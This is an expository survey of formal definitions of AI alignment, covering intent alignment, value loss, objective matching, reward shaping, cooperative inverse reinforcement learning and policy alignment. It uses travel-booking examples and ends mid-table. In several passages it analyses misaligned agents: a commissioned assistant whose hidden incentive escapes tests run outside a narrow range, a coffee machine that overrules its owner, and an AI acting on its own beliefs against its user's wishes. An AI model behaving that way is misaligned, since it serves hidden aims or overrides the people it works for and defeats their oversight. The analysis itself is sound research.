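# Formal definitions of AI alignment in decision-theoretic and causal models

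## The problem of defining alignment precisely

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that act on behalf of the people they serve. Its vocabulary comes partly from economics, where a *principal* is a person or group on whose behalf an *agent* acts. Here the agent is an AI system. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes how an agent's actions may fail to reflect the principal's interests after she hands over authority. Researchers have tried to define exactly when an agent is aligned with its principal. Some compare what the two prefer and believe, some borrow from the economics of contracts, and some draw causal diagrams of the agent's situation. Their definitions differ, partly because the informal idea of alignment covers several different ideas.

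Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, observe that alignment is a relation between two things, so a definition has to say what we are aligning and what we are aligning it to. Machine-learning papers answer both questions in several ways. Under one common definition, a system is aligned if it does what we want it to do, so a language model that makes up facts is to that extent misaligned. Under another, a system is misaligned if it is optimising for an undesirable effect. The choice of definition affects how we judge training that stops a model from making things up. Such training is clearly an improvement if alignment means doing what we want, but a researcher who fears that the model has a hidden objective may think it only makes the model more competent at pursuing that objective.

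### Behaviour and motive

The behavioural idea has a clear statement in work from the laboratory DeepMind. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, ask how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". They go some way towards making this formal. An agent acts in steps, and at each step it takes an action and receives an observation. Its *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every history of actions and observations so far. A solution to the alignment problem is then a policy whose behaviour accords with what the user intends. The definition is silent about how the agent arrives at its actions, and a giant lookup table with the right entries would pass. (Leike and colleagues do not claim to be first here: they credit Dewey, writing in 2011, with the first formal treatment of the problem.)

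Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defines an AI system A as aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction or miss a bad side effect and still be aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Suppose the assistant buys apples for H, thinking H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to do what H wants and was only mistaken about what that was. An aligned assistant would also try to find out which fruit H prefers when the decision matters enough to justify asking. Christiano used the more specific name *intent alignment* when he restated the definition in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

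One reason to consider a system's motives, even when its behaviour is good, is that improving its capabilities affects bad motives and bad judgement differently. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts a driver-assistance system that crashes with a recommender system that promotes polarising or addictive content. Better computer vision should reduce the crashes. The recommender, however, may already be extremely good at maximising engagement, the objective its designers specified, and a more capable recommender would exploit the gap between engagement and the intended goal more thoroughly. Hadfield-Menell reserves the term "alignment failure" for cases like the recommender, whereas a purely behavioural definition does not distinguish between the two.

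Another answer is that an AI system can behave well without having good motives. Christiano excludes from alignment locking an AI system in a secure box so that it can do no harm. The box is meant to prevent harm despite a difference in preferences, but it doesn't remove that difference.

Christiano calls his own wording of the motive definition extremely imprecise. He writes that it is unclear how words like "intention" or "motive" apply to an AI system, and he considers "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". The formal definitions are attempts to replace these phrases with something one can calculate.

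### Two travel assistants

Most of them start from decision theory, and a small example is enough to introduce the parts. Ana has an AI assistant that books her travel. It can book a train, which is worth 6 to her in any weather, or a flight, which is worth 10 if the sky is clear and 0 if there is a storm. These numbers make up her *utility function*: they attach to outcomes, and she prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. Her *beliefs* are the probabilities she assigns to states of the world, in this case storm and clear. The *expected utility* of an option is its utility in each state, weighted by the probability of that state and added up:

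EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

Here a is the option, s is a state of the world, p(s) is the probability of that state, and u(a, s) is the principal's utility from a in s. If a storm has probability 0.5, the flight is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the train is better. If a storm has probability 0.2, the flight is worth 8 and is better than the train. The two options are equally good when the probability of a storm is 0.4.

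The *faithful assistant* has exactly Ana's utilities. The *commissioned assistant* has Ana's utilities plus a commission, worth 5 to it, for every flight it books. The two are otherwise identical, and both know the probability of a storm.

| Probability of a storm | Train, to Ana and both assistants | Flight, to Ana and the faithful assistant | Flight, to the commissioned assistant | Faithful assistant books | Commissioned assistant books | Ana's loss from the commission |
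|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 8 | 13 | flight | flight | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 10 | train | flight | 1 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | train | train | 0 |

At 0.2 the assistants behave identically but have different motives. At 0.5 they act differently, and Ana is worse off by 1. At 0.95 the flight is so bad that even a commission of 5 doesn't make up for it, and they act the same again. The commission changes behavior only between 0.4 and 0.9.

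Each assistant has a policy, which here amounts to a threshold: the faithful assistant flies when the storm probability is below 0.4, the commissioned assistant when it is below 0.9. An optimal policy, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it, is one that maximises expected utility. From the highest expected utility any policy can reach, one gets a natural measure of how badly some other policy π serves the principal. This is its *value loss*, or regret:

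Loss(π) = max over all policies π′ of E[u under π′] − E[u under π]

Value loss compares the best policy with the agent's policy using the principal's utility function u, whatever the agent's own utility function is. Suppose half of Ana's trips have a storm probability of 0.2 and half have 0.5. The best policy is to fly on the former and take the train on the latter, for an average utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. The commissioned assistant always books flights, which gives her 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, so its value loss is 0.5 per trip. If all her trips had a storm probability of 0.2, its value loss would be zero, even though its utility function would still include the commission.

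So value loss measures behaviour over a particular mix of situations, and it can mislead about motive in either direction. A faithful assistant that reads an out-of-date forecast of 0.2 when the real figure is 0.5 will book the flight and leave Ana worse off by 1, exactly as the commissioned assistant does. A correct forecast would change the faithful assistant's choice but not that of the commissioned assistant, which already had one.

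A more awkward case is an assistant with no commission that wrongly believes Ana loves flying, and so adds 5 to every flight on her behalf. It makes the same bookings as the commissioned assistant at every storm probability, so the two cannot be distinguished from their bookings alone. Yet it is aligned by Christiano's definition, because its mistake is about what Ana wants, as in the apples and oranges example. Telling both assistants that Ana does not care for flying might distinguish them, because only the mistaken one has a reason to change its bookings. Defining "a reason to change" requires describing what would happen if some part of the situation were different.

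### Causes and interventions

A *causal model* consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. In Ana's case, the weather affects the forecast, the forecast affects the booking, and the booking and the weather determine how the trip turns out for her. If there is a commission, another arrow runs to it from the booking. Everitt and colleagues use a version due to Judea Pearl in which all the randomness comes from outside factors that the model leaves unexplained, and everything else follows from its causes by a fixed rule. They mark some variables as decisions and some as utilities. A decision has no rule until somebody supplies a policy, which then serves as its rule.

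An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside. It replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves every other rule unchanged. This is different from observing that X equals x. In the travel example, with the same mix of trips, half have a 0.2 chance of a storm and half have a 0.5 chance, and the faithful assistant books flights only when the chance is 0.2. On the recorded flights, Ana therefore met a storm 20% of the time and got an average of 8. Under do(booking = flight), she flies every time whatever the forecast, so storms hit 35% of her trips, the average of 0.2 and 0.5, and her average falls to 6.5.

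The distinction matters for alignment because questions about motive are often questions about interventions. Would the assistant still book the flight if flights paid no commission, and it knew that? (A contract that cancels the commission would bring its bookings into line without touching its preferences, which is a different achievement.)

### What a definition has to supply

Definitions this exact make it possible to prove results that could not be proved about a phrase like "not doing what we want". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a principal who gets utility from L features of the world and an agent whose reward function depends on only J of them, where J < L. (A *reward function* is the counterpart of a utility function in problems with many steps. It scores each step, and the agent adds up the scores over time.) Resources are limited, so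 what the agent spends on the rewarded features can be taken from the others. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising the incomplete reward indefinitely drives the principal's utility arbitrarily low. Everitt and colleagues likewise prove that the arrows of a diagram, without the numbers, are enough to determine whether certain incentives are possible in a situation.

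Exact definitions also help with measurement and testing. Value loss measures the harm in units of Ana's own utility. The thresholds mark the range of storm probabilities, from 0.4 to 0.9, in which the harm can be detected. A single trial at 0.5 is enough to distinguish the faithful assistant from the commissioned one. At 0.2, a thousand trials reveal no more about the commission than one does. An evaluator who did not know the range could easily run a large test entirely outside it.

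But the formulas can be applied only once someone has specified their inputs. This looked easy in the travel example because it had one principal, one set of probabilities, and utilities given in the story.

The first difficulty concerns preferences. If Ana's employer pays for the tickets, the employer has some claim to be the principal too, and may care about the fare more than she does. Leike and colleagues exclude from their paper the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade off those of different users, "despite their obvious importance". Any definition that uses u assumes some answer to these questions, even if only that the principal is a single person who knows what she wants.

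Differences in belief raise a separate difficulty. If Ana thinks a storm has probability 0.2 and the faithful assistant, with better data, assigns it 0.5, the assistant books the train. By Ana's probabilities, the train's expected utility is 2 lower than the flight's, which is 8, but by the assistant's it is 1 higher. Their utilities are identical, and the formula for value loss does not specify whose p to use. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian et al., 2025) therefore gives the principal and agent separate symbols for probabilities as well as for utilities, and treats the principal as uncertain about both the agent's probabilities and its utilities.

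These quantities are also hard to find in a real system. Herrmann and colleagues assume that principal and agent both maximise expected utility, but concede that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks. A network may prefer a train to a flight, a flight to a bus and a bus to a train, and no utility function can represent those preferences. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that a common definition of alignment covers a system's goals, values and behaviours, but that scientists largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, the most advanced systems have. It adds that research at the time therefore dealt only with behaviour.

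The objective developers trained a system on may not tell them what the system is trying to do. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's incentives with the objective that shaped it. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that they are trying to maximise it. Leike and colleagues propose a method that learns a reward function separately from the policy, and they count it as an advantage that whoever understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. If Christiano is right, a developer could write Ana's utilities exactly into the training objective and still not know which assistant the training had produced.

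## Alignment as sharing the principal's utility function

The simplest way to make "what H wants" calculable is to write down the principal's utility function and require the agent to have the same one. This definition, *objective matching*, needs a test for when two utility functions count as the same, because some differences between them don't matter.

Ana's numbers were 6 for the train, 10 for a flight in clear weather and 0 for a flight in a storm. Doubling them and adding 3 gives 15, 23 and 3. An assistant with the new numbers would book the same trips. It would also be indifferent between the train and the flight when a storm has probability 0.4, because 0.6 × 23 + 0.4 × 3 = 15.

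### When two utility functions are the same

A gamble yields each of several outcomes with some probability. Suppose a person can compare any two gambles, and her preferences never run in a circle. Suppose also that no outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else, and that mixing the same third gamble into two others never reverses her preference between them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that some utility function then ranks all gambles by expected utility exactly as she does. Two such functions, u and v, express the same preferences if and only if

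v(x) = a · u(x) + b, with a > 0

for every outcome x.

Ana, for example, is indifferent between the train and a flight with a 60% chance of clear weather and a 40% chance of a storm. Once we assign utilities to the stormy flight and the clear flight, the train's utility must be 60% of the way from the first to the second. The two utilities we chose freely only set the scale's zero point and unit, which are also all that differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

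Under objective matching, an agent is aligned if and only if its utility function is a positive rescaling and shift of the principal's. These functions form an *equivalence class*, and an agent is either in its principal's class or outside it. Saying how far outside requires a measure of distance. The commissioned assistant is outside because it values the stormy flight at 5, the clear flight at 15 and the train at 6, whereas a function in the principal's class would put the train 60% of the way from 5 to 15, at 11. The assistant is outside even on days when the chance of a storm is 0.2 and its bookings are perfect. Objective matching concerns what an agent would choose across all gambles, including those it never meets, so it comes closer to motive than a record of bookings does.

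Ranking the outcomes in the right order does not make an agent aligned. Squaring Ana's utilities gives 36, 100 and 0, which preserves their order, but an assistant with these utilities books the flight whenever the chance of a storm is below 0.64. At 0.5, it books the flight and lowers Ana's expected utility by 1, as the commissioned assistant does, even though it receives no commission.

Over gambles, objective matching is equivalent to a condition that looks weaker: the agent must agree with Ana wherever she has a preference, and may choose freely where she has none. Say she doesn't care about window seats, but her assistant adds 0.1 to the utility of any option with one. The assistant must choose between an aisle seat on the train and a window seat on a flight with a storm probability of 0.405. The flight is worth 5.95 to Ana and 6.05 to the assistant, so the assistant books it, although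 Ana prefers the train. The loss is tiny, but any weight the agent puts on something the principal is indifferent to will make it choose wrongly in some near-tie.

### Rewards over many steps

Most AI systems make a sequence of decisions, and their designers score them with a reward function R(s, a, s′) of the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. The agent maximises the expected value of a discounted total, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This raises the question of when two reward functions rank every policy in the same order.

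Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact answer for environments with finitely many states and actions, all of the states reachable. Two reward functions produce the same ordering if and only if one can turn the first into the second by combining these changes:

- *Positive scaling*: multiply every reward by the same c > 0.
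- *Potential shaping*: choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.
- *Redistribution over successor states*: change how the reward depends on where an action happens to lead, while keeping its expected value the same for each state and action.

Potential shaping is the least obvious of these. Suppose Ana is at home or with a client in another city, and every day her assistant leaves her where she is or sends her to the other place. Going to the client is worth −1 to her, each further day there is worth 2, and everything else is worth 0. Let γ be 0.5, Φ(home) = 0 and Φ(client) = 4. The table also includes two cruder changes, which add a bonus for every arrival at the client's.

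| | Ana's reward | After potential shaping | Arrival bonus of 2 | Arrival bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home → home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home → client | −1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Client → client | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Client → home | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total from home:** stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| go once and stay there | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| go back and forth forever | −1.33 | −1.33 | 1.33 | 12 |

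The shaped reward gives each policy the same total from home as the original reward, even though it rewards the outward journey, gives nothing for being at the destination and heavily penalizes the assistant for bringing Ana home. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) when the agent enters a state and subtracts Φ(s′) one step later, when discounting multiplies it by γ, so the two cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which no policy can affect. Adding a constant to every step's reward is a special case in which Φ is the same everywhere. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the technique in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), as an addition to the positive linear transformation of ordinary utility theory.

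The arrival bonus has no such repayment. With a bonus of 10, the best policy is to send Ana back and forth forever. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats a textbook example of the same failure, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that an added term preserves the ordering of policies under every original reward exactly when all policies are equally good under that term alone. The shaping term passes this test, but the bonus fails it because an agent rewarded only with the bonus would much prefer going back and forth.

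With a bonus of 2, the best policy stays the same, but the other two swap ranks. An assistant that plans perfectly would serve Ana as well with this reward as with her own, but one that missed the best policy and chose its second-ranked policy instead would give her the worst of the three. Sharing optimal policies is therefore a weaker condition than sharing the same ordering of policies, as Skalse and Abate also prove.

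For alignment, the more important limitation is that redistribution depends on the environment. If storms in the flight example always have probability 0.5, a reward of 5 for every flight, whatever the weather, has the same expected value as Ana's 10 or 0, and the two rank all policies alike. In a place where the probability is 0.2, the assistant with the flat reward still takes the train, which gives her 2 less per trip on average. So an agent can match its principal in one environment and not in another. If we want agreement about every gamble over whole histories, including gambles no policy could produce in the present environment, we have to rule out redistribution. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also shows that scaling, together with shaping that uses one potential for all starting states, corresponds to a rescaling and shift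 of the total reward, which is the equation v = a · u + b with histories as the outcomes.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A developer who accepts objective matching still has to write down the principal's utility function, and people often misstate what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues therefore propose *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a model in which a robot tries to maximise the human's reward without initially knowing what that reward is. The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour.

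Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game with two players, a human and a robot. At the start, the state of the world and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants, are drawn at random. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only the probability distribution it was drawn from. At every step, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and observe what the other did. Both get the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ, and then the world moves to its next state. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

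In CIRL, the human can take the robot into account when choosing how to act, whereas in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the robot watches someone who acts as if it weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

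Let θ be 0.49, a slight preference for staples. On her own, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed she was simply choosing what she preferred would infer only that θ is below 0.5, average the possibilities to 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Under the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Her teaching and the robot's learning both follow from the shared reward, without either being instructed.

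The paper also reports a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, in which robots did better after demonstrations chosen to teach than after ordinary expert demonstrations. It also shows that the game is easier to solve than most games with hidden information. The only private information is the human's knowledge of θ, so the robot only needs to track the state of the world and its current probabilities for θ.

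CIRL also resolves the case of the assistant that wrongly believes Ana loves flying. If we write its utilities over trips, it fails objective matching even though it is trying to do what she wants. In CIRL, its objective is Ana's reward, whatever θ is, so it has the right objective but a bad estimate of θ.

The commissioned assistant, on the other hand, can't appear in the model, because giving both players the same reward rules out any conflict of interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this assumption by contrasting AI with economics, where employees have their own desires. They argue that misalignment in AI arises entirely from missing information, since a developer who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. But that assumes the system will pursue the objective its developer gives it, and Christiano doubts that trained systems will. CIRL is best read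 as an account of the problem that remains once the system has the right objective, not as a test that a given system could pass or fail.

### Assistance games

CIRL also assumes a single human who has fixed preferences and knows them exactly. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell treats it as the base case of *assistance games*, a wider class of decision problems in which a human and an AI system share a goal but have different information about it. In an interview on AXRP, he says the game we are really in has many people, rewards that change over time, and much that the players cannot see. A later thesis, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, addresses the last of these by modeling a human and an assistant who may each see only part of the world.

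Hadfield-Menell's own extension covers a principal who is still learning what she likes. Suppose she repeatedly asks a machine for one of several coffees, the machine decides which to serve, and only she learns how it tasted. If the coffee was good, she asks for it again, and if it wasn't, she picks at random. A machine that knows this rule can infer from her requests whether she liked each cup, and the pair can then learn as fast as a single ideal learner. The opposite rule, in which she moves on after a good cup and repeats a bad one, would be just as informative if the machine knew it. But if the machine expects one rule and she follows the other, it will mistake the cups she liked for ones she disliked, and vice versa. Hadfield-Menell finds that the pair can then end up minimising her utility.

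This result is striking for objective matching because the machine in this example shares her utility function exactly. The definition allows a matched agent to fail through false beliefs, as it does here, or through incompetence. Experience does not necessarily correct the mistake. Another of Hadfield-Menell's coffee machines learns that its owner nearly always orders high-calorie drinks, and attributes her occasional low-calorie orders to early-morning error. She is actually keeping to a weekly calorie budget, which the machine cannot represent, and it starts to overrule her. He shows that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about can keep taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

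### Translating a preference

Giving a robot literally the same preferences as a person can be absurd. Suppose Ana wants to drink coffee in the morning. A robot that copied this preference would want to drink coffee itself, and in the *AXRP* interview Hadfield-Menell describes one that washes its own face first. We want a robot that makes the coffee while Ana washes her face.

A robot can share Ana's utility function if utilities are attached to outcomes that mention people by name. "I drink the coffee" is a different outcome depending on who is speaking, but "Ana drinks the coffee" is the same outcome for both of them, so they can assign it the same utility. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) builds this in by defining the robot's payoff as the human's reward. Some preferences take more judgement to translate into this form. If Ana likes to cook, for example, the robot has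 to know whether she wants dinner to be made or wants to make it herself.

### When there is no function to match

Defining alignment as sharing the principal's utility function assumes that she has one, which requires her preferences to be complete and consistent. People's preferences often aren't, and humanity's as a whole surely aren't. A machine with limited computing power can also only approximate consistency. So a definition meant for real people and machines can't start from utility functions.

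A weaker definition assumes only that the principal has some preference ordering, which may be incomplete, and requires the agent to prefer y to x whenever she does. It places no constraint on the agent where she has no preference. Suppose Ana can't choose between a week's hiking and a week with her sister. She still can't choose when the hiking is €50 cheaper, so she isn't indifferent between the two, because then the discount would decide it. Her assistant has booked the discounted hiking. It swaps that for the visit, and then swaps the visit for hiking at full price. The definition allows both swaps, but Ana is now €50 worse off by her own preferences. An assistant could avoid this by never ending up with an option she ranks below one it has already given up, but that is an extra rule about sequences of choices, which doesn't follow from her ordering. The definition also assumes that principal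 and agent divide the world into the same options, and they may not.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, mount a broader attack on what they call the preferentist approach. They break it into four theses:

1. People's behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
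2. Rational agency is the maximisation of expected utility, and we should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system aligned with one person acts to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. An AI system aligned with many people does the same for their aggregate preferences.

They dispute the claim about behaviour because people systematically depart from optimal choice, for instance when the framing of a question changes their answer. They also point out that people construct preferences from reasons and values, some of which people may be unable to compare on a common scale. They object to expected utility as a standard because, they argue, an agent can be rational without conforming to it, and it does not determine which preferences are acceptable. They object to aggregation because the total may not track anyone's welfare, and because people would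 have an incentive to misreport what they want.

The thesis about a single person is nearly the same as objective matching. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it treats preferences as static, complete, and independent of context and of other people. If Ana loves flying this year and dreads it next year, she has two utility functions, and the definition does not specify which one her assistant should match. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), current methods of training language models on human preferences still treat those preferences as static and the same for everyone.

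The natural reply is that utility is an idealisation, like a frictionless plane. Hadfield-Menell says something close to this on *AXRP*. He calls assistance games mainly an analytical tool, and doubts that building current systems as solutions to them would by itself reduce the largest risks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves grant that rational choice theory has been enormously successful in economics.

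The reply works well for negative results. If a coffee machine can share its owner's perfectly definite utility function and still minimise her utility, we have little reason to expect alignment to be easier when the owner's wants are vague. The reply also works for narrow tasks. When Ana books travel, she trades money against time and comfort, probably at rates steady enough to write down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning reward functions for roughly this kind of task, where people are willing to put their values on one scale.

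Idealizing the principal as having a utility function works much less well when that function is the alignment target. A physicist who ignores friction can add it back later, because there is a fact about how much friction there was. But if a principal has no settled preference between going hiking and seeing her sister, an assistant that assigns numbers to both is making the decision for her, since she has no preference for it to approximate. Such cases will not be rare for a general-purpose assistant, because career moves, friendships and where to live are the sort of thing people can't put on one scale.

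Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that such a system should aim to act as a good assistant would, by standards that the people affected have negotiated. This handles Ana's holiday better, because a good assistant would ask her. But what a good assistant would do is about as hard to calculate as what H wants.

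## Whose beliefs an aligned agent should act on

Even when Ana has a settled utility function that her assistant knows, the two can disagree about what to book if their probabilities differ. Say Ana puts the chance of a storm at 0.5, the assistant puts it at 0.2, and hearing the assistant's figure would not change her mind. The flight is worth 5 by her probabilities and 8 by the assistant's, while the train is worth 6 by either, so the assistant needs to know whose probabilities to use.

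### Three definitions

Let p be the principal's probabilities, q the agent's, and u the principal's utility function. Under the *known-utility definition*, an aligned agent chooses the option a that maximises

Σₛ q(s) · u(a, s)

This is objective matching plus the agent's own beliefs. Agents rarely know u, so the *estimated-utility definition* averages over what it might be. The agent gives a probability q(θ) to each hypothesis θ about what the principal wants, and maximises

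Σ_θ q(θ) · Σₛ q(s) · u_θ(a, s)

where u_θ is the utility function she would have if θ were true. (The formula assumes that her wishes are independent of the weather.) *Policy alignment* requires the agent to do what the principal would want it to do by her own beliefs. In the simplest case that means maximising

Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

The disagreement about the weather separates policy alignment from the other two. To separate the other two from each other, suppose Ana and the assistant agree that a storm has probability 0.2, but the assistant thinks there is an even chance that she dislikes flying, which would lower the value of every flight by 5. In fact, she does not dislike flying.

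| | Known-utility | Estimated-utility | Policy alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree about the weather | flight (8 against 6) | flight (8 against 6) | train (5 against 6) |
| The assistant is unsure of her wishes | flight (8 against 6) | train (5.5 against 6) | flight (8 against 6) |

The estimated-utility definition is the natural way to formalize Christiano's intent alignment. The assistant that wrongly believes Ana loves flying satisfies this definition, but it fails the known-utility definition, just as it failed objective matching.

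However, rescaling the utilities under one hypothesis changes the average over hypotheses, even when it leaves the preferences under that hypothesis unchanged. If we divide all the utilities by 10 under the hypothesis that Ana hates flying, the averages become 4.15 for the flight and 3.3 for the train, and the assistant books the flight. So somebody has to put the hypotheses on a common scale, and Ana's preferences under each hypothesis don't determine one.

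The definition is also very permissive. We could describe the commissioned assistant as certain that Ana wants it to earn commissions, and under that description it satisfies the definition. To exclude such cases, we have to require that the agent's estimate of what she wants responds to evidence about her.

### The case for using the principal's beliefs

The decision theorist Abram Demski proposed policy alignment in a post of that name, *Policy Alignment* (2018). Stuart Armstrong, who works on inferring human values, had challenged Demski to give examples of an agent that learns your utility function, optimises it, and still isn't aligned with you. Demski's formula for what the human wants is slightly richer than the one above. The agent should take the action a that maximises

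Σₛ p(s | the agent does a on evidence e) · u(s)

where s ranges over complete descriptions of the world and e is everything the agent has observed.

The reference to e matters because it lets the agent's information in through the principal's opinion of that information. Suppose Ana's 0.5 is an average: on half of all days the assistant's forecast is 0.2, on the other half it is 0.8, and she thinks the forecasts are accurate. By her own beliefs, the best policy is to fly when the forecast is 0.2 and take the train when it is 0.8, which is worth 7 on average, against 6 for always taking the train. A policy-aligned assistant then books the flight on a 0.2 day, just as the others do. The definitions give different bookings only if Ana, told that the forecast was 0.2, would still put the chance of a storm above 0.4. (Trusting the assistant's judgement on every possible decision is a much stronger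 condition than trusting it on this one.)

An agent restricted to the principal's beliefs can still outperform her, because it can search through far more plans than she could and score each one by her probabilities and utilities.

In Demski's main example, an AI's prior and evidence lead it to consider a plan very likely to have many good consequences, while humans consider the plan very likely to have many bad ones. The AI has to decide before anyone can test who is right. An AI that maximises human utility by its own beliefs carries out the plan, while a policy-aligned one doesn't. Demski grants that this situation should never arise, and that an AI with the right utility function might itself want safeguards, since people want to be involved in big decisions about their future.

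Whether the humans should be glad of the AI's restraint depends on whether its confidence was justified, which is not specified in the example. In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah gave an example in which the AI is right by stipulation. Shah argued that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket for its user, even though the user would disapprove because they don't know that it knows. Ideally the AI would explain itself first, but in the example it can't. Shah thought that optimising the right utility function would not itself be bad, and that the reasons to build an AI that does what we prefer are practical, because the right function is hard to learn and errors could be catastrophic.

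Demski answered that whether an aligned AI buys lottery tickets depends on what the human thinks of its beliefs about lotteries. If the human thinks those beliefs are badly calibrated, they have no reason to want the AI to buy tickets. If the human thinks they are reliable, they will like the policy of buying in such cases, so a policy-aligned AI will buy.

The lottery is an easy case for this answer. If a ticket costs €2 and the prize is €1 million, the principal should want the AI to buy whenever she thinks its claim to know the numbers has more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of being right. She would object only if she thought the AI's confidence was almost worthless. The plan with possibly terrible consequences is harder, because she needs to trust the AI much more before she approves it.

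But Shah's example does show that policy alignment can leave a principal worse off, since she loses the prize if she wrongly dismisses the AI as deluded. Shah would be happy with an AI that had exactly the right probabilities and utility function, even if it couldn't justify them to anyone. Demski doesn't necessarily object to calling such an AI aligned, but says that this is not the post's notion of alignment, and that humans would have no reason to trust the AI and might reasonably want to shut it down. The known-utility definition is therefore attractive if we already know that the AI's beliefs are good. A principal deciding whether to run the AI doesn't know that, and to her an AI that knows the numbers may look identical to one that only thinks it does.

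### The predictor and the box

In Demski's other main example, a predictor puts either $10 or $1,000 in a box, and an AI can take all the money or half of it. The predictor puts in $1,000 if it predicts that the AI will take half, and $10 otherwise. The AI starts with a database of proven theorems, one of which establishes what the predictor has done.

An AI that maximises human utility using its own beliefs already knows how much is in the box, so it takes everything. The predictor foresaw this, so the AI gets $10. A human who hasn't seen the proof would expect a policy of taking half to yield $500 and a policy of taking everything to yield $10. An AI that uses the human's probabilities can therefore take half and get $500.

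One commenter objected that a proof of what the predictor does is also a proof of what the AI will do, so the AI has nothing left to decide. The commenter thought that without the proof, an AI with its own beliefs and a good decision theory could also get the $500. Demski replied that the AI may not recognise the proof as settling its own choice, especially if the predictor reasons from different axioms. Removing the proof would help, but then the designer has to decide what else the AI should start out not knowing. An AI that knows too little can't work out what its policies would lead to. Demski suggests using what the human knows as the starting point.

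The human's ignorance helps in this example only because a predictor rewards agents that don't know a particular theorem, so the example gives little reason to prefer human beliefs in a decision about a flight.

### Which of her beliefs?

One obvious worry about policy alignment is that human beliefs are often poor. Demski replied that people can learn almost anything eventually, and that if they trust an algorithm's output more than their own judgement, the AI can use that algorithm on their behalf. But people's probabilities are probably also incoherent, so the AI would have to decide which parts of them to treat as errors. Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", doubted that his own prior contained anything he would want an AI to adopt uncritically. If probabilities measure something objective, he would rather the AI used its greater intellect to find the right ones. He saw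 a stronger case for using his own if they only express how much he cares about each possible world.

A policy-aligned AI also needs its own beliefs to estimate the principal's probabilities and utilities, and those estimates can be wrong. Demski considers such errors less dangerous, because an AI that knows humans would strongly oppose a plan won't carry it out, however good it thinks the plan is.

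Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* offers a variant that uses the principal's improved beliefs. It scores an action by how good she would judge it after an idealised process of reflection, and the AI maximises its expectation of that score. Ana's reflection could include studying the forecast or finding out how the AI knew the lottery numbers. Christiano notes that the reflection only has to make her as wise as the AI, because the AI can't base its choice on consequences it can't anticipate. The difficulty is defining which process of reflection counts as ideal.

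### Why beliefs and utilities are hard to separate

All three definitions treat the principal's beliefs and utilities as separate, but her choices may not be enough to distinguish them. Suppose Ana books the flight. She may give clear weather a probability of 0.8 and have her usual utilities. Or she may give it a probability of 0.5, but care 1.6 times as much as usual about everything that happens in clear weather and 0.4 times as much about everything that happens in a storm.

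| | Flight | Train | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
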